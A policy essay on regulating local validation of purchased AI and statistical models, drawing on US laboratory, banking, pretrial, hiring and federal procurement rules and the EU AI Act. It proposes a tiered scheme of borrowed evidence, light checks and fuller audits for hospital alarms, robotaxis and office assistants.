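In most places, a deployer could skip nearly every check described so far without breaking the law. But some older fields have rules or official guidance for organisations that buy a test or model from somebody else. Under these, the buyer can usually rely on the vendor's evidence for some questions but is expected to check the rest itself.

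### Blood tests

Before it reports any patient's result, an American clinical laboratory that buys an FDA-cleared analyser and doesn't modify it must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of values it can report. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. CustomsMobile's *Standard* reproduces the rule as it stood in February 2026.

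The check on normal values can be small. In a common method, the laboratory tests 20 healthy local people and accepts the manufacturer's range if no more than two results fall outside it. A normal range usually covers 95% of healthy people, so a range that suits the local population would fail this check about 8% of the time. If 20% of healthy local people fell outside the range, it would fail about 79% of the time.

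A laboratory that modifies the test, or uses one that the FDA hasn't cleared or approved, must establish the performance figures itself. It must also find out how small an amount the test can detect and which substances interfere with it. According to FindLaw's *Standard*, it must also establish any other characteristic the test needs to perform. In both cases, the laboratory bases its calibration and control procedures on the figures it has confirmed, and documents the work.

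Laboratories can buy samples with a known concentration and check whether a machine gives the right answer. No one sells an equivalent for hospitals that want to test an AI model, but a vendor could supply 100 artificial patient records along with the score its model should give each one. If the hospital's copy produced the same scores, the hospital would know that it had installed the right version correctly. The laboratory rule's second check would still matter, because matching scores don't show how the model performs on the hospital's own patients.

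### Bank models

Banks buy models that predict, for example, which borrowers will default. On April 17, 2026, federal supervisors issued new guidance on such models, replacing guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats validating vendors' products as an important part of managing risk. A bank can validate a model itself or hire someone else to do it. It should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens. The supervisors say the same principles apply even though a vendor may withhold its code or data.

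How much validation a model needs depends on its *materiality*, meaning how much of the bank's business relies on it and for what purpose. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it more important. A material model needs a much more rigorous review, generally before its first use. A bank with an urgent need can start using the model sooner, but it should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

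The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, lists "streamlined expectations" for validating vendors' models among the changes from the 2011 guidance.

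The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Its methods do suit models whose output is a number that a bank can later compare with an outcome. But novelty is usually a reason for more checking, and the banks that adopt agents first have the least experience to rely on. The supervisors plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents, and say banks should rely on their own risk management in the meantime.

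### Risk scores in court

Before trial, some California courts use scores that estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. A 2019 state law, SB 36, requires the agencies that produce these scores to validate their tools at least once every three years. The agencies must use the most recent data from their own jurisdiction, or data from a similar one in California if they have none (LegiScan, 2019). They must also check for bias by gender, race and ethnicity.

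An agency can work on this with the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* provides validation studies of four tools for courts that took part in a pilot programme. The tools' names suggest that one came from Ohio and two from Virginia, which is a good reason to test them on Californians. Agencies must make the studies public, and the council reports each year on what happened to the people released.

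The three-year interval is long. If a tool's accuracy collapses at a random moment between two validations, courts will rely on bad scores for 18 months on average before the next validation. The data also have a gap, because a person in jail can't miss a court date. If judges detain most people with high scores, the agency can't learn much about whether those scores were right. A hospital has the same difficulty once staff begin to act on its alarm.

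### Hiring tests

Psychologists' dispute over whether each employer should validate its own hiring tests also shaped American regulation. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, published in the Code of Federal Regulations, require a validation study only if a test has an adverse impact on some group. As a rule of thumb, regulators treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass a test, the ratio is 0.7, so the employer needs evidence that the test is valid.

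The employer can borrow that evidence from another employer or the test's publisher. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of other validity studies* (2000) sets three main conditions:

- The study clearly shows that the test is valid.
- People in the two jobs do substantially the same major work, as shown by an analysis of both jobs.
- The study examined fairness for each racial, ethnic and sex group that makes up a significant part of the local labour market.

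Even then, the employer can't borrow a study if other differences are likely to affect validity significantly. An employer with many branches can use one study for all of them, unless differences between the branches are likely to have that effect. If the study didn't examine fairness and the employer can't feasibly do so, it can use the study until evidence from elsewhere shows that the test is unfair. Casemine's *No assumption of validity* (2016) adds that a test's reputation or its publisher's promotional literature can never replace evidence.

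These conditions would adapt well to clinical AI. A hospital could borrow another hospital's study if both used the same version of a system for the same purpose, the study reported results for the groups the hospital treats, and nobody knew of a difference likely to matter, such as another make of scanner. This is a practical version of Pearl and Bareinboim's advice to mark every mechanism that may differ between two places. It has the same weakness, since an employer or hospital can overlook a difference or choose not to look.

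The guidelines may not survive much longer. The Justice Department concluded in 2026 that they are unconstitutional because they pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, dates that opinion to June 9 and has removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission projected in its agenda that it would rescind its part of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027, though the National Law Review reported that the commission had not yet issued a final rule. The objection is to the event that triggers validation, so a legislature could keep the conditions for borrowing a study and use a different trigger.

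### What must deployers do under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act assigns most of the testing of "high-risk" systems to the *provider*, roughly the vendor, who must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

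None of these duties requires a hospital to measure how many cases an alarm catches among its own patients. A hospital could give the alarm representative data and never learn that the alarm misses half the dialysis patients with the disease. The duty to suspend the system doesn't help much, because a hospital that has never measured the alarm's sensitivity will rarely have reason to suspect a problem.

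A provider could close this gap by writing a local test into its instructions, which the hospital would then have to follow, but a company competing for sales has little reason to do that. The European Commission has more reason to close the gap, and it could use its guidelines on Article 26 to do so. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, now requires the Commission to publish those guidelines (text on EUR-Lex).

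Some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires the deployer to describe how it will use the system, who could be affected, what could go wrong and how it would respond. The deployer must report the results to the authorities and update the assessment when circumstances change. It can rely on an earlier assessment, including the provider's, "in similar cases", but the article doesn't define similarity. The American hiring guidelines are stricter because they require an analysis of both jobs.

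Article 27 applies only to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and social benefits. An alarm that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device falls under Annex I, so Article 27 wouldn't require a hospital to assess it. For the listed uses, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum, unlike the Act's fully harmonised duties for providers, and that member states can demand more of public bodies. If that is right, a country could require its benefits offices to test a fraud detector on local claimants before using it.

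Article 25 is the Act's closest equivalent to the laboratory rule on modified tests. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces it with the amendments. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then give the deployer information and technical access, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a use. The Omnibus added fines for providers that don't cooperate. A hospital that uses the product as sold has no comparable right to the raw scores or to results from each test site.

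These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the main reason for postponing them was that the technical standards were not ready:

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
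| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 |

Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes their design. Cooley explains that the exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a private hospital could buy an unchanged alarm in 2029 without taking on the duties in Article 26. Medical device law would still apply to the product. The American laboratory rule has a similar exemption for tests that laboratories were already using before April 24, 2003.

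Such exemptions mean deployers don't have to re-examine every old purchase, but they still apply after changes at the deployer's own site, such as a new scanner. A better exemption would end when either the product or its setting changes.

### The American government as a buyer

Federal agencies in the United States, unlike European hospitals, must test "high-impact" AI before they use it, under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The testing has to reflect the results the agency expects in the real world. An agency that can't see the vendor's code or data still has to test, for example by sending the system queries and checking the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

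Agencies had a year to meet this and other minimum requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Such waivers are sensible for emergencies, but the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system. The main restraint is that agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

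Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted treatment approval shows that a determined buyer can find problems after launch. The pilot, called WISeR, covers six states and uses six vendors. Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of them in the first three months. The problems included late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and an online portal for healthcare providers that wasn't ready at launch.

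A test on old requests could have exposed incorrect denials before anyone waited for treatment. It probably wouldn't have exposed the late decisions, which can depend on how many requests arrive at once and how many reviewers are on duty. The Texas figures show how often clinicians reversed the software's denials, but not how many requests it wrongly approved. It made sense to look for incorrect denials first, because the vendors gain from denials.

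Medicare did not announce the compliance demands. The public learned of them because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Until then, a private insurer could have hired one of the same vendors without knowing what Medicare had found. Medicare is also an unusually powerful customer, and a vendor might take much longer to answer a compliance demand from a 50-bed hospital.

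### Which systems and deployers should a law cover?

A law can list the uses that need a check, as the EU's does, or let deployers judge each system's importance, as American bank supervisors do. With a list, a company knows years ahead what it will have to do, and it can't avoid the work by calling a sepsis alarm trivial. But legislators will leave out some dangerous uses and include some harmless ones. Deployers can judge their own uses better than legislators can. According to the bank guidance, similar models may present different risks at two banks. But the department that wants the model may also be the one that rates it.

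A law could list a few uses that always need local evidence, such as diagnosis, and require deployers to record why they consider any other use low-risk. Inspectors could then act on a bad reason, and a good one would take a few minutes to write.

Exempting small deployers would save money where testing is least efficient. But a missed case harms a small hospital's patients just as much, and the vendor's data are less likely to include similar hospitals. The $30 billion threshold for banks makes more sense because a small bank's bad loans mostly cost the bank and its investors, while a hospital's faulty alarm hurts people who had no say in the purchase.

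The law could instead let a small hospital use evidence from a similar site, as California's pretrial law lets an agency without its own data use data from a similar jurisdiction. The hospital would still have to explain why the other site was similar, count its own alarms and check its own data feed.

### When is a light check enough?

Following the laboratory rule, the law could require a light check for any product that the deployer uses as sold, and a full audit for products that the deployer has modified or that fail the light check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 hospitals buy the disease alarm and that it works badly at 100 of them. A full audit at every hospital, at Stanford's average of $11,500, would cost $11.5 million. A light check might cost $1,000 per hospital, plus $500,000 for one shared study. If the light check flagged 80 of the 100 bad sites and wrongly flagged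 45 of the 900 good ones, the law would require 125 full audits, for a total cost of about $2.9 million.

This scheme saves about $8.6 million but misses 20 hospitals where the alarm works badly. It is the better choice if each of those alarms does less than about $430,000 of damage before monitoring catches it. That is a safe assumption for a tool that predicts missed appointments, but it may not be for an alarm that can leave patients untreated. If it isn't, the law would need a stricter light check or more full audits.

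Much depends on what the light check can catch. Matching the vendor's scores on artificial records finds installation errors, and counting alarms in a silent trial finds a bad threshold. Neither test would have caught the main fault in Epic's first sepsis model, its reliance on doctors' own suspicions. It took a shared study to find that. If a law required the light check without the shared study, hospitals would mostly confirm that they had installed the vendor's model correctly.

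The law also has to say when deployers must test again. A fixed interval is easy to enforce, but it forces deployers to retest systems that haven't changed and lets faulty ones run until the next scheduled test. Industrial plants instead use a procedure called management of change, in which any modification leads to a test of whatever it could affect. Legislators would find it hard to define which changes matter. California dropped a similar duty for driverless cars partly because companies said the word "material" was unclear.

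A measured trigger for retesting would be clearer. For each update, the vendor could run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past patients and report how many get a different result. Suppose 21 patients gain an alarm and 19 lose one. The total number of alarms rises only from 170 to 172, but 40 patients get a different result. A law might require deployers to retest when more than, say, 1% of results change.

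Any rule that requires a new check after an update gives vendors and hospitals a reason to postpone updates, even those that fix security flaws. The bank supervisors' exception for urgent needs would help. A hospital could install an urgent fix at once, watch the alarm more closely and finish the test within a month.

### Who supplies the evidence, and who tests?

Deployers can't run local checks without the vendor's help. A law could entitle every buyer of a high-risk system to the terms that a large health system might negotiate, such as results for each test site, raw scores and notice of updates. The repealed federal label for American health software supplied only part of this information. Vendors already hold it, so most of the cost would come from preparing it once. Small hospitals would benefit most because they can't bargain for it.

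Vendors usually object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. That concern is fair for code and training data, but a competitor could not copy the model from a table of missed cases at each hospital. A stronger objection is that a start-up that has tested its product at only one site would look worse than a large company that has tested at ten. Arguably it should look worse, since buyers know less about how its product will perform elsewhere.

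Accredited testing organisations could run local checks for deployers that lack experts. By using one protocol at many sites, they could find problems that a single hospital would attribute to chance. But a tester that needs the vendor's next contract may hesitate to publish a bad result. If there are few testers, queues will delay even good products. Hospitals may also treat a tester's certificate as proof that the product works everywhere.

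The bank guidance sets a useful standard for reviewers, *effective challenge*, which requires expertise, independence and enough standing to get something changed. An outside tester may have the first two, but it has no such standing inside a hospital. The law could give the tester that standing by requiring the hospital to answer each finding in writing before it switches the system on. To protect the tester's independence, vendors could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose who tests which product.

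### Publication or lawsuits?

Hospitals learn little from each other's unpublished tests. California requires that tests of pretrial tools be published. A similar duty for clinical AI would reduce publication bias and let researchers pool many small tests.

People could easily misread the results, however. If 100 hospitals test a good alarm on only 25 cases each, about 22 will report a sensitivity below 75% by chance, and a newspaper could run a worrying story about any of them. Fear of such stories might lead hospitals to test as little as the law allows, or to define a case in a way that makes the alarm look better. A public register could reduce these problems by requiring one definition, publishing the counts with their margins of error and reporting the pooled result first.

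Some people would rather have no mandate and let the courts deal with harm afterwards. The deployer then decides how much to test, knowing that it may have to pay damages if it tests too little and someone is harmed. That avoids the cost of useless tests, and a liability rule doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. A court can also look at details that no statute could anticipate.

Liability works only if injured people sue and win, and a patient whose alarm stayed silent may never learn that there was an alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untested alarm has a 20% chance of being bad, a bad one does $2 million of harm in its first year, and patients recover 2% of that from the hospital. The expected harm is $400,000, which easily justifies an $11,500 audit that would prevent most of it. But the hospital should expect to pay only $8,000, so it saves money by not testing.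 If patients recovered 3%, the hospital would expect to pay $12,000, and the audit would just about make financial sense. The hospital's decision could therefore depend heavily on the share of harm that patients recover, which nobody knows.

Testing can also make a hospital's legal position worse. If a hospital measures an alarm's sensitivity at 65% and keeps using it because it still helps some patients, a patient whose condition the alarm missed could cite that result in a lawsuit. To reduce this risk, the law could presume that a hospital took reasonable care if it ran the required checks, published the results and acted on them. Some hospitals would do only the minimum to qualify, but that would still be better than no testing, provided a patient could overturn the presumption by showing that the hospital had ignored a known fault.

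### One scheme for three systems

These choices fit together into a fairly simple scheme. The deployer of a high-risk system must have evidence that its safety claim holds locally, but can borrow it from a similar site. It runs a light check before launch, and a full test only if it has modified the system, can't find a similar site or fails the light check. The vendor has to supply the information that this requires. Here is how the scheme would apply to three systems:

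| | Hospital alarm | Robotaxi service in a new city | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the deployer can borrow | A shared study of the same version at similar hospitals | The same software's record under similar conditions elsewhere | None required |
| Light check | Artificial records and a two-week silent trial | A list of local differences, drills with emergency crews and a cap on mileage | An entry in the company's list of AI systems |
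| What calls for a fuller test | Modified software, new laboratory equipment or an odd number of alarms | A new type of road, new software that drives differently or a serious incident in any city | A use that affects people's rights, money or safety |
| What gets published | Cases caught, cases missed and false alarms | Miles and crashes in each city | Nothing |

A hospital with 100 stays a week would see about 34 alarms in a two-week silent trial if its patients resembled the vendor's, and 95% of such trials would produce between 24 and 44. If there were 60 alarms, the hospital would have to find out why before going live. If there were 23, the disease might be rarer there, and the hospital could compare its own disease rate with the vendor's. It would never have to find 250 cases of its own. In the United States, Medicare could make the light check a condition of participation, which nearly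 every hospital needs.

A robotaxi company has no separate buyer to ask it for evidence, so the state or an accredited tester has to ask instead. The company could use its record of driving in Miami rain to support a launch in Phoenix, as long as the software was the same and the storms were comparable. It couldn't use results from city streets to support a freeway service. That would need separate evidence, which could come from a test track in any state.

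Unlike California's current rules, the scheme would not require a company to drive 25,000 miles in each new area if it had good evidence from similar ones. But it would be stricter about software updates, requiring a check whenever one changed how the cars behave, even in a city where they had driven for years. The company could run the new version on recordings of past drives from each city and look closely at every case where it acted differently from the old one. Congress may still limit what states can require of these companies, and a federal regulator would then need to ask for the same evidence.

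The law would not require a test for an assistant that drafts emails and summarises meetings, because an employee can usually spot a bad draft before sending it. A company might still want to test whether the assistant shows people files they shouldn't see, but that is mostly its own risk to manage. Keeping a list of such systems takes little effort and makes it easier to notice when one is used for something more serious.

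Suppose the personnel department starts using the assistant to rank job applicants. The software is the same, but the company has changed its purpose to hiring, which is on the EU's high-risk list. From December 2027, the company could therefore become the provider under EU law, with a provider's duties to test accuracy and document the system. If the original vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it would not have to hand over the technical information the company needs. The company would do better to buy a product made for hiring and ask that product's vendor for a validity study from a similar job.
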